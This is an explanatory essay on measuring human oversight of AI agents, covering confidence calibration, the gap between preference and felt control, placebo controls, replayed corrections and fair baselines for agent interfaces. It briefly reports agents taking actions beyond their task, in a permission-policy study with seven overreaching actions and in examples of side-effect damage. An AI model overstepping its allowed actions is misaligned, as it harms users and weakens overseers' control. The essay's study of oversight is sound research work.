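Comparing confidence on all 24 wrong answers, whatever the verdict, is one way to avoid the problem. Confidence on these answers rose from 3.58 to 4.50, so the rise doesn't depend on looking only at the misses. On the 24 correct answers, it barely changed, from 4.75 to 4.71. The rise isn't entirely bad, because 13 of the 24 verdicts on wrong answers were justified rejections, and people should be confident when they have caught an error.

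The harm is clearer in discrimination, the difference between participants' confidence when they were right and when they were wrong. With the ordinary trace, their mean confidence was 4.49 when they were right and 3.31 when they were wrong. With the new display it was 4.54 and 4.82, so they were no longer more confident when they were right. This difference matters most for answers people accept. When participants accepted an answer with the ordinary trace, their confidence averaged 5.05 if the answer was correct and 3.64 if it was wrong, so low confidence was a useful warning. With the new display the two averages were almost the same.

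This is still weak evidence. The gap between correct and wrong acceptances shrank by about 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.7 if the verdicts are treated as independent. They aren't, because each person gave eight. The 11 missed errors in each condition came from at most 11 people and possibly as few as six, and the same people could appear on both sides of the comparison. One or two participants who tend to give high ratings and missed both of their errors could move the average considerably. The published interval for missed errors treats the two groups of verdicts as separate samples, so it may be too narrow or too wide.

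The paper also gives nine such intervals for accuracy, time and confidence, and only the one for confidence in missed errors excludes zero, barely. If the display had no effect and the nine results were independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one interval would exclude zero. The results overlap, so 37% is only a rough guide, but it is a good reason to repeat the study before relying on its most striking number.

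Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their participants don't represent the wider public, they tested only one agent, and their sample was too small for high statistical power. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have made accuracy more similar across the displays. The researchers also describe their confidence scale as self-defined and call for a more nuanced measure.

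They suggest that the green check marks may have contributed to the false confidence, because a row of them is easy to see and some were wrong. One participant said of the display, "It just seems like it's 100% confident". Another accepted a result because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. The links in the new display are another plausible explanation. Participants often checked the parts they could settle easily, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. The links may have led them to more of these successful checks, each of which made them a little surer. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some people the same list and links without the marks. If confidence in wrong answers stayed high, the marks would not be the cause.

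### How to ask about confidence

A better measure would ask for a probability, such as "How likely is it that this answer is correct, from 0% to 100%?" A response of 30% then means that the person thinks the agent is probably wrong. Researchers should also ask whether the person would approve the agent's action, because someone who thinks an irreversible payment is 90% likely to be correct may sensibly refuse to approve it.

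People also need a reason to be candid. Some may say 95% to look competent, or 60% to avoid embarrassment. Researchers can pay a bonus that shrinks with the Brier score. If the shopper believes that her verdict has a probability *p* of being right and she states *f*, her expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when she states exactly what she believes. If she believes 70%, saying so costs her 0.21 on average, while claiming 100% costs 0.30.

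A bonus for confidence can reward judges for overstating it. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) describes a scheme in which judges gained 0.60 for a correct answer given with complete confidence, lost the same amount if it was wrong, and received smaller sums for more cautious answers. The scheme encouraged judges to abstain when they were less than 60% sure. But the researchers calculated that a judge who was right 70% of the time would earn most by always claiming complete confidence. If judges did this, their ratings wouldn't show whether they were right 70% or 95% of the time.

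Feedback can teach people what their confidence percentages mean, for instance by showing that only six of the ten verdicts they gave at 90% were right. A brief look at the results may not be enough, since it didn't improve calibration among the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied. Practice runs with feedback should come before the comparison of interfaces, because if feedback comes between the two interfaces, researchers can't easily tell its effect from that of the second interface.

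Finally, researchers should ask for confidence right after the verdict and before revealing the correct answer, because people who know the outcome may misremember how sure they were. A rating given before the person has seen the run can show whether she overestimates her ability to supervise, but it doesn't help her decide which of today's verdicts to recheck. *Metacognition about the past and future* explains that someone can be well calibrated on average in such advance ratings by stating her usual success rate every time, as in the table row where the shopper says 70% for all ten verdicts.

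## Does preferring an interface mean having more control?

A user's preference for an interface isn't evidence that she can direct the agent with it. If she says she likes the one-line trace best, she is right about what she likes, so researchers can't test her answer as they would test a confidence rating, by checking whether the user's verdict was correct. Designers can easily mistake preference for control when papers on new interfaces report preference and controllability side by side, as the HierarchiCraft paper does.

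Preferences are still worth measuring. A display that exposes every error doesn't help if people switch it off after a week, and comfort matters to someone who works with an agent all day. People may also want to decide some things for themselves, whether or not the result improves. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent that asked before placing an order but not before choosing among several valid options. This frustrated them, and one insisted on making such choices personally. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant valued being able to take over the browser to follow up something unexpected. That is a good reason to want control, even if the benefit wouldn't show up in a success rate.

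People may also prefer an interface for reasons that have little to do with control. It may look better than the plain log beside it, or take less effort to use, as the one-line trace does. It may appeal because it is new, and ten minutes of use won't show whether that appeal lasts. Participants can often guess which design the researchers built, and some will favor it out of politeness. They may also enjoy having a control to use, whatever it does.

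Researchers can weaken most of these influences. They can give both designs the same fonts and colours, run several sessions, and have someone outside the design team ask the questions. They can also let participants choose an interface for one more task and offer a bonus for doing it correctly. The bonus gives participants a reason to think about which interface works better, but they may still choose the wrong one.

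### Liking a display and checking with it

The second Magentic-UI study shows how much the answer can depend on the question. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve people judge finished runs with three hand-made displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The citation display explained the agent's answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. The specification display listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met. The full Magentic-UI trace was always available beside these displays.

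At the end, participants ranked the three displays and the full trace by preference. Some also ranked them by how well they thought each would help them check the agent's work. In this table, 1 is the best possible rank, and the counts are arithmetic from the published percentages:

| Display | Preference (mean rank) | Perceived help in checking (mean rank) | Right verdicts on wrong outputs | Mean time per run (seconds) |
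|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2.08 | 2.25 | 65% (15 of 23) | 525 |
| Citation | 2.17 | 2.50 | 52% (12 of 23) | 390 |
| Flowchart | 2.75 | 3.25 | 39% (9 of 23) | 391 |
| Full trace | 3.00 | 2.00 | not tested alone | not tested alone |

People liked the full trace least but thought it would help them most, because it was detailed. A designer who asked only about preference would have dropped the display that users considered most useful for checking. The study can't show whether users were right, because nobody worked with the trace alone.

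The specification display was the best liked of the three new displays and also had the highest accuracy, but this is weak evidence that preference is a good guide to accuracy. Each display came with its own three runs, two wrong and one right, so the specification display may have had easier errors. Its users also turned to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display, so some of its success may be due to the trace.

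The scoring also changed. Participants could answer "Insufficient information to confirm", and the researchers realised during the study that this was a valid answer for some runs. The first author decided which runs these were before the analysis.

The rankings are no more reliable than the accuracy figures. Across twelve people, the specification display's ranks add up to 25 and the citation display's to 26, so the two could have tied if one person had ranked one of them a single place differently. Each of the four options received at least one first-place and one last-place ranking. For perceived help in checking, the paper gives the number of participants as three in its text but eight in its table. Eight must be right, because three whole-number ranks can't average 2.25.

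### The appeal of having a control

Ellen Langer (1975) used the term "illusion of control" for people's expectation that they will succeed more often than the objective odds justify. According to this idea, people who choose their own lottery ticket feel more likely to win, although every ticket has the same chance. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) describe how researchers took such findings as evidence that even a trivial choice can benefit people when it doesn't get them anything better. If the same holds for people overseeing AI agents, a stop button could make them feel in control even if it did nothing.

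Later writers have questioned the illusion of control. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a blog post, argues that the effect is less robust than Langer's paper implied and cites four replication experiments by Kühberger and colleagues (1995). Collins, in another post with the same title, objects to the usual design. Most experiments ask about random events, over which people have no control, so any error must be an overestimate. Collins contrasts this with research by Gino, Sharek and Moore, who varied how much control people had over whether a mouse click changed a colour.

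This objection matters for agents because they usually follow some instructions and not others, so a user can underestimate her control as well as overestimate it. A study that gives everyone a disconnected button can detect only overestimates.

In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) tested placebo controls, settings that do nothing, in an interview study and an online study of social media feeds. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't behave as expected, users often took responsibility, even if the control was random. Similarly, a user whose agent ignores a correction may blame her own wording and never suspect that the message didn't get through.

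A later test by a team that included Vaccaro found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) showed a Twitter feed to 762 people from a probability sample of US adults. Some had a working slider for the popularity of posts, some had a placebo slider, and some had no slider. The placebo raised satisfaction only slightly, and follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

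Hsu and colleagues also tested four explanations for the earlier result. People might expect a slider to improve the feed and then see what they expect. They might have learned to find clicking satisfying. They might value having a control available even if they never use it. Or the placebo might not have been inert, because the original slider shuffled the feed, which might have brought up more varied and surprising posts.

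To separate these explanations, Hsu and colleagues gave people a chronological or random feed, with or without a placebo slider. Satisfaction rose only among people who used the slider, which fits the first explanation and counts against the idea that merely seeing a control is enough. But people chose whether to use it, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

An interface can also give users real but slight control. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust it a little. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) make the stronger claim in *Plan-Then-Execute* that people can overcome their aversion to algorithms only when being able to modify results gives them a sense of control. Greater acceptance is useful if the algorithm does better than its users would, but harmful if being able to change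 one date on a booking persuades someone to accept a bad itinerary.

Even preference and felt control don't always go together. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) tested changes to the TikTok feed meant to strengthen users' sense of agency. Participants liked a feed divided into pages best, although its measured effects were subtler.

### Replaying an intervention

Researchers can measure effective control without asking anyone how they feel. For a given intervention,

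effective control = *P*(goal met when the intervention reaches the agent) − *P*(goal met when the same intervention is withheld),

where *P* is a probability. The subtraction matters because an agent sometimes corrects itself. If it would have restored the lamp order anyway, the shopper's message deserves no credit for the result.

Researchers can use a replay to compare what happens with and without the user's message, which a single run can't show. Suppose the shopper sees that the agent has cancelled the wrong order and types "Restore 4417 and cancel 4423". The software then saves the agent's conversation, the state of the browser and the shop's records, and the researchers make two copies. In one, the agent receives the message. In the other, it pauses for just as long and continues without the message. Both copies run to the end with no further help, and the researchers check which orders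 stand. They should repeat each version several times.

Here is an invented comparison of two ways to correct an agent, with 100 corrections for each:

| | Chat box | Plan editor |
|---|---|---|
| Felt control (1–7) | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Goal met when the correction reaches the agent | 62% | 50% |
| Goal met when the correction is withheld | 50% | 50% |
| Effective control | 12 percentage points | 0 |

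Users feel equally in control with the chat box and the plan editor, but only the chat box changes how often they get what they want. The plan editor may fail because the agent has already read the plan by the time users edit it and doesn't reread it.

An average gain of 12 points can hide corrections that do harm. Suppose the researchers ran each version once, and the version with the chat-box correction succeeded in 24 cases where the other failed, but failed in 12 where the other succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about 0 to 24 points. Some of these pairs would have had different outcomes anyway, since the agent doesn't do the same thing every time. Repeated runs would help show which corrections do harm.

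The figure also applies only to moments when people intervened. If they intervene in 30% of tasks, a gain of 12 percentage points per correction raises the overall success rate by 3.6 points. Someone who overlooks every error never intervenes, which leaves nothing to replay, so researchers also have to report oversight quality.

To run a replay, researchers need an environment they can reset, such as a copy of an online shop, because they can't restore a live website to an earlier state. They also need to know the user's goal at the moment of the intervention, since several participants in the first Magentic-UI study changed their goals during a task. Four participants in that study wanted to go back to a faulty step, change something and let the agent continue from there. A product that offers this already stores much of what a replay requires.

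### Side effects, delays and lasting corrections

A correction can achieve the stated goal and still damage something else. The agent might restore the lamp order by cancelling every other order from that day. In the HierarchiCraft sessions, a participant's correction fixed the start date of a hotel booking but moved the end date from July to August. Researchers should compare everything the agent changed in the two copies, including things the user never mentioned.

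Success rate is a poor measure of a stop button, because a stopped agent doesn't finish the task. Researchers can instead record the time from the click to the agent's last action and count the actions it takes in between. A two-second delay may be harmless while the agent is reading a page but too long if it is about to send a payment. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists interruption, pausing and takeover as ways to keep the environment from changing faster than people can make corrections.

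Stopping an agent also leaves the task unfinished. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, an agent worked on pages with dark patterns, which are design tricks that lead people to do things they didn't intend. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the tricks when they supervised the agent, often because they ended the task when it did something unexpected. This let them avoid the harm without giving them control over the task, so a study should score the two separately.

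*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used a design that can compare how much control people felt with what the agent actually did. Each session contained 18 agent actions, 11 necessary for the task and 7 that went beyond it. Someone who blocks everything prevents all 7 excesses but also loses all 11 useful actions. Afterwards, participants rated how far they had felt in control and marked each action the agent had carried out as fine, not what they wanted, or not sure. Researchers can use these answers to find people who felt in control while the agent did things they didn't want.

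Finally, researchers can test whether a correction carries over to the next task. Suppose the shopper tells the agent to keep the order for her new flat, and a week later she has another duplicate order. Researchers can start that task from two copies of the agent, one that received the earlier correction and one that didn't, and subtract one success rate from the other, as before. They should also include a task in which the old correction would be wrong, such as sending a gift to the old address, to check whether the agent applies the correction everywhere.

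### Working, inert and absent controls

A replay can't show how having a control affects people's feelings. To test that, researchers can randomly assign people to three groups, like those Hsu and colleagues used for the Twitter feed. One group has a correction box that works. The second has a box that looks the same and replies "Noted", but the message never reaches the agent. The third has no box.

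The difference in felt control between the second and third groups is the placebo effect. Comparing the first and second groups shows how much a working connection improves felt control and results. If the first two groups feel equally in control but the first gets better results, researchers can't use ratings of felt control to distinguish a working box from a disconnected one.

The inert version must change only what people believe. A fake pause button that freezes the display for ten seconds gives users time to read, so they may catch more errors. The shuffled feed raised the same doubt. Users may also discover that the box is fake, because it is easier to see that an agent has ignored an instruction than to judge whether a feed is showing more popular items. Researchers should therefore ask participants for ratings after each task and, at the end, whether they thought the control worked.

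Such a test needs many people. If the true success rates are 62% and 50%, each of those two groups needs about 265 independent tasks to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. Researchers can answer the question about results without deceiving anyone by using a replay with a working control, because the user's correction reaches the agent and they withhold it only in a copy. The three-group test is worth running mainly when researchers want to study the feeling of control itself.

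Placebo settings deceive users, so using them needs a justification. Hsu and colleagues report that the American Medical Association's guidelines prohibit placebo treatment without the patient's informed consent. In a 2013 survey, 76% of respondents found a placebo acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21% thought it was never acceptable. Hsu and colleagues consider placebo settings on social media rarely ethical, because users have different goals and may rely on the feed for news.

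If an agent's stop button doesn't work, someone could lose money or files. Researchers should therefore use invented accounts and a simulated shop, and keep a working way to end the session. They can say in the consent form that some controls may not work, without saying which. This warning probably makes participants feel somewhat less in control, but it does so in both groups that have a box. Afterwards, researchers should explain what was fake and let people withdraw their data. These precautions would not justify putting a control that doesn't work in a product.

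### Involvement in planning and execution

He and colleagues compared people who could intervene with people who couldn't, but didn't measure how much control they felt they had. They analysed data from 248 people recruited online, who used an agent based on GPT-3.5, now an old model, in a simulated environment. The two-by-two design varied whether participants could edit the agent's plan and whether they could intervene while it carried the plan out. Those who could intervene approved each action, gave the agent feedback, or specified the action themselves.

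There were six tasks, and involvement helped with some and did harm in others. The table gives the share of correct final results for all six and for the three that differed most clearly:

| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Two currency exchanges | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
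| Planning a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

The agent turned each main step of its plan into a single action. In the currency task, its plan put both exchanges into one step, so one of them never happened. People who joined only during execution could reject or rewrite an action but couldn't add a step, so they couldn't fix the missing exchange even though their controls worked. Those who could edit the plan could have split the step, but few ended up with a correct result.

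In the trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could correct this during execution. But in the alarm task, the original plan was right, and people who could edit it made it worse on average.

These differences show the effect of offering a control, which depends on whether people notice a fault, know what to change and get the agent to comply. A replay shows only what happens after someone makes a change. Measuring both would show whether most people failed at the currency task because they never edited the faulty step or because their edits didn't work.

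He and colleagues conclude that involvement in execution brings more consistent benefits than involvement in planning. The trip task supports this, but it was the only task in which involvement in execution significantly improved the final result. For this analysis, they left out cases in which editing had made the plan worse. Excluding those cases is a sensible way to isolate the effect of execution, but it also removes the harm people did while planning and raises the success rate for full involvement from 56% to 58%. The unfiltered figures are better for judging involvement as a whole. The overall differences between the four groups weren't significant.

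Participants who could edit the plan were less confident in it, and those who could intervene during execution were less confident in the execution. Both forms of involvement increased workload, and trust in the agent didn't differ significantly. More than 80% of the usable comments were positive, although only 52% of the results were right.

People also often misjudged whether to trust a plan. On the three tasks that began with a flawed plan, their yes-or-no trust matched the plan's quality in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and group. The plans were clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for, which may explain why people trusted them.

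### Preventing problems and correcting them

A plan can also give people control by preventing problems they would otherwise have to correct. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four strategies with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on their ability to correct them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with equally strong gains in successful intervention once a problem was visible.

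Passi and Singh call it steering when users shape an agent's task, constraints and permissions before it starts. A study that counted only successful interventions would miss the problems that steering prevents. Counting problematic actions would include this benefit, but on its own it might suggest that users can correct the agent when they can't. If a plan prevents the easy problems, the remaining ones may be harder to correct, so the success rate of interventions can fall even if users are no worse at intervening.

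This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the damage plan editing did in the alarm task, because Chen and colleagues counted problematic actions, whereas He and colleagues scored whether the task ended correctly. An agent can avoid problematic actions and still fail the task. No strategy was best on all the subjective measures, and the clearest differences were in trust. According to the interviews, whether people intervened also depended on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement, so giving them another button wouldn't solve that problem.

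### Checkpoints that people liked

In the main study by Zhou and colleagues, most participants preferred the interface that was also faster on average. The 48 participants supervised a scripted agent in shopping, image editing and Overcooked. In each domain, they completed one task with intermediate checkpoints, which a model placed to minimise expected time, and another in which they confirmed only at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. Thirty-nine participants preferred the checkpoints, seven preferred confirming only at the end, and two had no preference.

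The time saved depended on when the agent made its error. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Catching an early error soon saves the agent from redoing the many later steps that depend on it. When the error comes late, there is little to redo, and the user has already spent time on earlier checks.

Every task in this comparison contained an error, though each participant also completed one error-free task outside it. At the accuracy the researchers assumed for their agent, 66% to 69% of runs would contain an error. In an error-free run, a checkpoint adds time without catching anything. If these runs lose about 12 seconds, as runs with a late error did, the same checkpoints would save time on average only if at least a quarter of runs contained an error. The model would schedule fewer checkpoints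 for a more accurate agent, which would reduce the time lost.

Some of the reported figures don't fit together. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes, but seven tasks at the average time of 247 seconds would take nearly 29. The agent's execution made up 78% of the recorded time, so the researchers may have included waiting time that participants didn't sit through. The overall test also covers 144 pairs of tasks, while the tests for the three domains add up to 137. Neither problem casts doubt on the preference for checkpoints, but the size of the saving is less certain than the reported 13.54% suggests.

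Participants also credited the checkpoints with benefits the study didn't measure. In the survey, 81% agreed that checkpoints reduced errors and 83% agreed that they helped prevent harmful ones. The agent's first error was scripted, and the main results don't include how many errors people missed. Checkpoints may well have prevented later mistakes by stopping the agent sooner, but the times can't show whether more tasks ended correctly.

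The study also could not test whether corrections work. Participants marked the first wrong step, and the scripted agent redid everything from there. A real agent might misunderstand the correction or repeat the mistake, and people might then like the checkpoints less. Replaying the corrections from the same checkpoints with a real agent would show how much of the saving remains.

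## What should a new agent interface be compared with?

The checkpoint study used the same scripted agent with both of its interfaces, so the agent can't be the reason people finished sooner with one of them. Comparing the checkpoints with another company's agent would have tested the interface and the agent together, and the time saved might have come from the agent.

Suppose that people using a new interface get 80% of their online orders right. Here are five baselines with invented results:

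| Baseline | Orders right | Lead of the new interface | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product people use now | 68% | 12 points | Would users do better if they switched? |
| The same agent with a plain trace | 77% | 3 points | Does the new display help? |
| The same agent with nobody overseeing it | 74% | 6 points | Does a person with this interface improve on the agent's own work? |
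| A person without an agent | 82% | −2 points | Do people get better results with the agent than without it? |
| A neural-only agent with its own display | 65% | 15 points | Does the whole system beat one that plans with a language model alone? |

A designer could truthfully report any of these differences. The 15-point difference would look the most impressive, but only the 3-point difference isolates the effect of the display.

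Comparing a new interface with the current product helps users decide whether to switch. The AgentGUI study, for example, used the Hermes agent's own dashboard as its baseline. But two products usually differ in many ways, so designers learn little about which feature helped. Using a plain trace of the same agent's work as the baseline, as in the final Magentic-UI study, removes most of these differences. The plain version should still be something that someone might want to use, because almost any display will beat one that hides, for example, the order number three menus down.

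An agent without oversight is the easiest baseline to add, because researchers only have to run it and score the results. He et al. included this condition, and their agent did almost as well alone as it did when people could intervene in both planning and execution. Without it, readers might have credited the people with most of the correct results. When the baseline is a person working without an agent, researchers need to compare time as well as accuracy, because many shoppers would accept two more wrong orders in a hundred if the agent saved them enough work.

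### People, agents and both together

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* compared working alone with overseeing an agent. Each of 22 participants did eight online tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator in eight others. Every website contained one design trick, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and conditions and didn't tell participants that the study was about such tricks.

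Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the trick 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing Operator. According to the paper's text, oversight helped in 14 tasks, but its table shows an improvement in ten. In four of the others, everyone avoided the trick in both conditions, and in the remaining two, people did worse when overseeing. Each task's percentage in each condition is based on about 11 people, and one of the two declines was due to a single person.

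These figures can't show how much the overseers contributed, because Operator was already good at avoiding the tricks. When the researchers ran it without a person, it avoided 11 of them and stopped to ask the user in the other five tasks. Splitting the tasks accordingly gives these averages:

| Tasks | People alone | People overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 11 in which Operator avoided the trick by itself | 90% | 98% |
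| 5 in which Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

If the recordings participants watched showed the same behaviour, the rise from 90% to 98% probably reflects the agent's choices more than people's oversight. In the five tasks where Operator left the decision to the user, people avoided the trick only about half the time. That was still better than working alone, perhaps because the agent's question drew their attention to the risky step.

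An agent that gave up whenever it would have asked would have avoided all 16 tricks and left five tasks unfinished. Whether the people improved on Operator therefore depends on how much a finished task is worth. The paper proposes that future tests of agents use a completion rate that excludes tasks in which the trick worked. This score would also suit tests of human overseers.

Oversight also narrowed people's attention. Participants said they had not noticed a manipulative design 66% of the time when overseeing the agent and 59% of the time when working alone. One explained, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

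A stricter baseline is the person or the AI working alone, whichever performs better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied it in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* to 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI alone and both together. The combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

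When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (−0.54). One team found both patterns using the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to follow the AI.

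If that explanation holds for agents, oversight that helps today could do harm once a better model powers the agent, even if the interface stays the same. Researchers would need to measure the unsupervised agent again after every major upgrade.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the results. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 effect sizes (9%) allowed this stricter comparison, because the other experiments hadn't measured the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some extraction errors may remain.

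The earlier analysis found no significant effect of explanations, while the update links them to larger gains over people working alone. The update also links dividing the work between person and AI to better results on the stricter test. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory, because experiments with explanations or divided work may differ from the rest in other ways.

The averages may not carry over to agents, because in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the decision. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to that analysis, argues that study designs can keep people from learning how to work with an AI. Oversight can also be worth having even when it fails the stricter test, because an organisation may need a person in charge for legal or safety reasons. It is then useful to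 ask which interface serves that person best.

Researchers who use the stricter test should find out in a separate trial whether the person or the agent is better. Suppose both have a 60% chance of getting any task right. On 25 tasks each, the higher of their two scores will average about 65% by luck alone. If the person and agent working together also have a 60% chance, they will appear to fall about five points short on average.

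### HierarchiCraft and its missing comparison

Zhou and colleagues chose neural-only baselines for HierarchiCraft, the system they designed after their formative study. HierarchiCraft also uses a language model, but a symbolic planner, which follows explicit rules, determines what to do next. The planner uses a hierarchical task network to split a goal into smaller and smaller subtasks until only single actions remain, such as a click.

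A method is a recipe for splitting up one task. It lists the subtasks in order and states preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the planner may use it. For the lamp case, the methods might look like this:

- Remove the duplicate order (precondition: two open orders contain the same item)
  - Find both orders
  - Pick the one going to the old flat
  - Cancel it (precondition: the shop hasn't sent it yet)
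    - Open the order page
    - Click "Cancel order"
    - Check the order's status

HierarchiCraft's language model drafts an outline, which the system turns into methods of this kind. The planner discards methods whose preconditions don't match the current state of the environment, ranks the rest by a score based on context and past success, and proposes the best one before the agent acts. If the shop had already sent the lamp, the planner would have to find another method, such as arranging a return. But the planner can check only the preconditions it has, so if the method were just to pick the first order, the agent could still cancel order 4417.

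The display shows the planner's own tree, with a box for each task. Users can open or hide branches, approve a whole subtask or a single step, and pause at any level. They have three ways to correct the agent:

- They can choose another method whose preconditions hold, which also updates that method's score.
- They can describe a new method in ordinary language, and the system translates it into symbols.
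- They can refine, reorder or replace boxes in the tree.

The system stores all these corrections. If the shopper changed "pick the first order" to "pick the one going to the old flat", the planner should follow the new rule the next time she has a duplicate.

The abstract says that a comparative evaluation found better understanding, oversight and confidence. The list of contributions gives different outcomes, "user preference and improved controllability over neural-only baselines". The draft on an author's website doesn't include the evaluation. It ends after describing the system, and doesn't say which baseline agents were used, how many people compared them or how the researchers measured controllability. Its pages still have a template's placeholder for the conference name. No later version with the results seems to have appeared by October 2026, so readers can't assess the comparative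 claim.

"Neural-only" also needs a definition. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, count a system as neurosymbolic only if it has explicit symbols with defined operations, and those operations take part in training or in producing the output. A plan in ordinary prose doesn't qualify, but a program that an agent writes and runs may, and many agents built around a language model do this. Researchers should therefore specify exactly what their baseline agent can do.

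The baseline must also be strong. Zhou and colleagues cite 2024 papers in which language-model agents reached only 30% accuracy on multi-step benchmarks. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so beating one from that time would be weak evidence of an advantage over current products. HierarchiCraft also stores corrections, so a fair baseline should have some memory too, such as a text file of the user's past corrections that the agent reads before each task.

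### Separating the planner from the display

HierarchiCraft differs from an ordinary language-model agent in its planner, display and correction tools. If users did better with HierarchiCraft in a comparison of the two, researchers couldn't tell which difference had helped.

The correction tools alone can differ in several ways. Estevam Hruschka and co-authors (2026) describe AMBIPOM, a prototype in which people and a language model plan together. It separates corrections by mode (describing a change in words or altering the plan's structure), scope (the whole plan or a chosen part) and level (details or broad steps). HierarchiCraft's editable boxes differ from a plain chat box in mode and probably in scope.

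Suppose that researchers give everyone the same correction tool, a text box, and vary only the planner and the display. Each of the two planners appears once with a list of steps and once with a tree. Here are invented correction rates, meaning the share of the agent's errors that users get put right:

| | List display | Tree display |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model planner | 50% | 62% |
| Symbolic planner | 58% | 80% |

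A study that compared only the language-model agent with a list and the symbolic agent with a tree would find a gap of 30 points. The other two cells show that changing only the display adds 12 points and changing only the planner adds 8. If the two effects added up, making both changes would give 70%. The actual figure is 80%, so the remaining 10 points come from combining the two changes.

This split starts from the language-model agent with a list. Adding the tree to a symbolic planner would gain 22 points. Across both planners, the tree adds an average of 17 points, so a paper that reports how many points the display adds should state which comparison it means.

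Both of the less obvious combinations seem feasible. Zhou and colleagues cite several tools that put a hierarchical display on a language-model system, including WaitGPT, which shows the steps of a data analysis. They also describe VAL, which people use mainly through chat, although it turns instructions into symbolic structures.

The difficulty is getting enough participants. If every task counts as an independent observation, about 36 tasks per group give an 80% chance of detecting the 30-point gap. Detecting the extra 10 points from the combination would take about 700 tasks in each of the four cells. A small team could instead compare the two displays using only the symbolic planner, which would test the interface but not the planner. Detecting the 22-point difference would then take about 65 tasks per group.

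### If the parts belong together

Zhou and colleagues might reply that the planner and the display can't be separated. In HierarchiCraft, the planner executes the tree itself, and the system checks each edit against the preconditions and the state of the environment. A tree on top of a language model only shows what the model has written. The agent may do something else, and an edit may only add a line to the prompt. The word "tree" would then mean different things in the two rows of the table.

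This is a serious objection to attributing the 12 points to trees in general. The four-cell study can test it, because if the objection is right, a tree should help far more with the symbolic planner than with a language model. If it helped just as much with a language model, designers could get the benefit without rebuilding the agent.

*Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) argues for making at least some of an agent's procedures explicit, so that they can be inspected and modified, while allowing others to stay inside the language model. A study could therefore include an agent whose planner keeps explicit rules only for risky steps such as payments.

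A team that can't build the intermediate versions can still claim that its whole system beat a named rival on the tasks tested, but it can't credit the planner or the tree separately. It can partly separate their effects by removing one part at a time, for example by hiding the preconditions or switching off the memory for corrections. Mättas and colleagues look for such "remove-one-component" tests in the work they survey, and they label comparative statements as measured, claimed or not evaluated. HierarchiCraft's advantage over neural-only agents has so far only been claimed.

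Researchers can also remove the language model and keep the symbolic part. *L.E.A.R.N* (Smith and MacLellan, 2025) compared a hybrid system with a baseline that used only a task network, and the hybrid learned skills such as solving quadratic equations from fewer demonstrations. This shows the benefit of adding a language model to a symbolic system. Testing the benefit of adding a symbolic system to a language model requires a separate comparison with a neural-only baseline.

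### What the conditions must have in common

Even a study with the right baseline can mislead if the conditions differ in ways that have nothing to do with its question.

| What may differ | How it can mislead | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | A newer model does better work with any display | Use the same model and version throughout |
| Agent error rate | Users of the better agent have less to correct | Seed the same errors in both conditions |
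| Information shown | The tree helps only because it includes the address | Put the address in the list as well |
| Speed | A slow agent gives people more time to read | Play the actions at the same pace |
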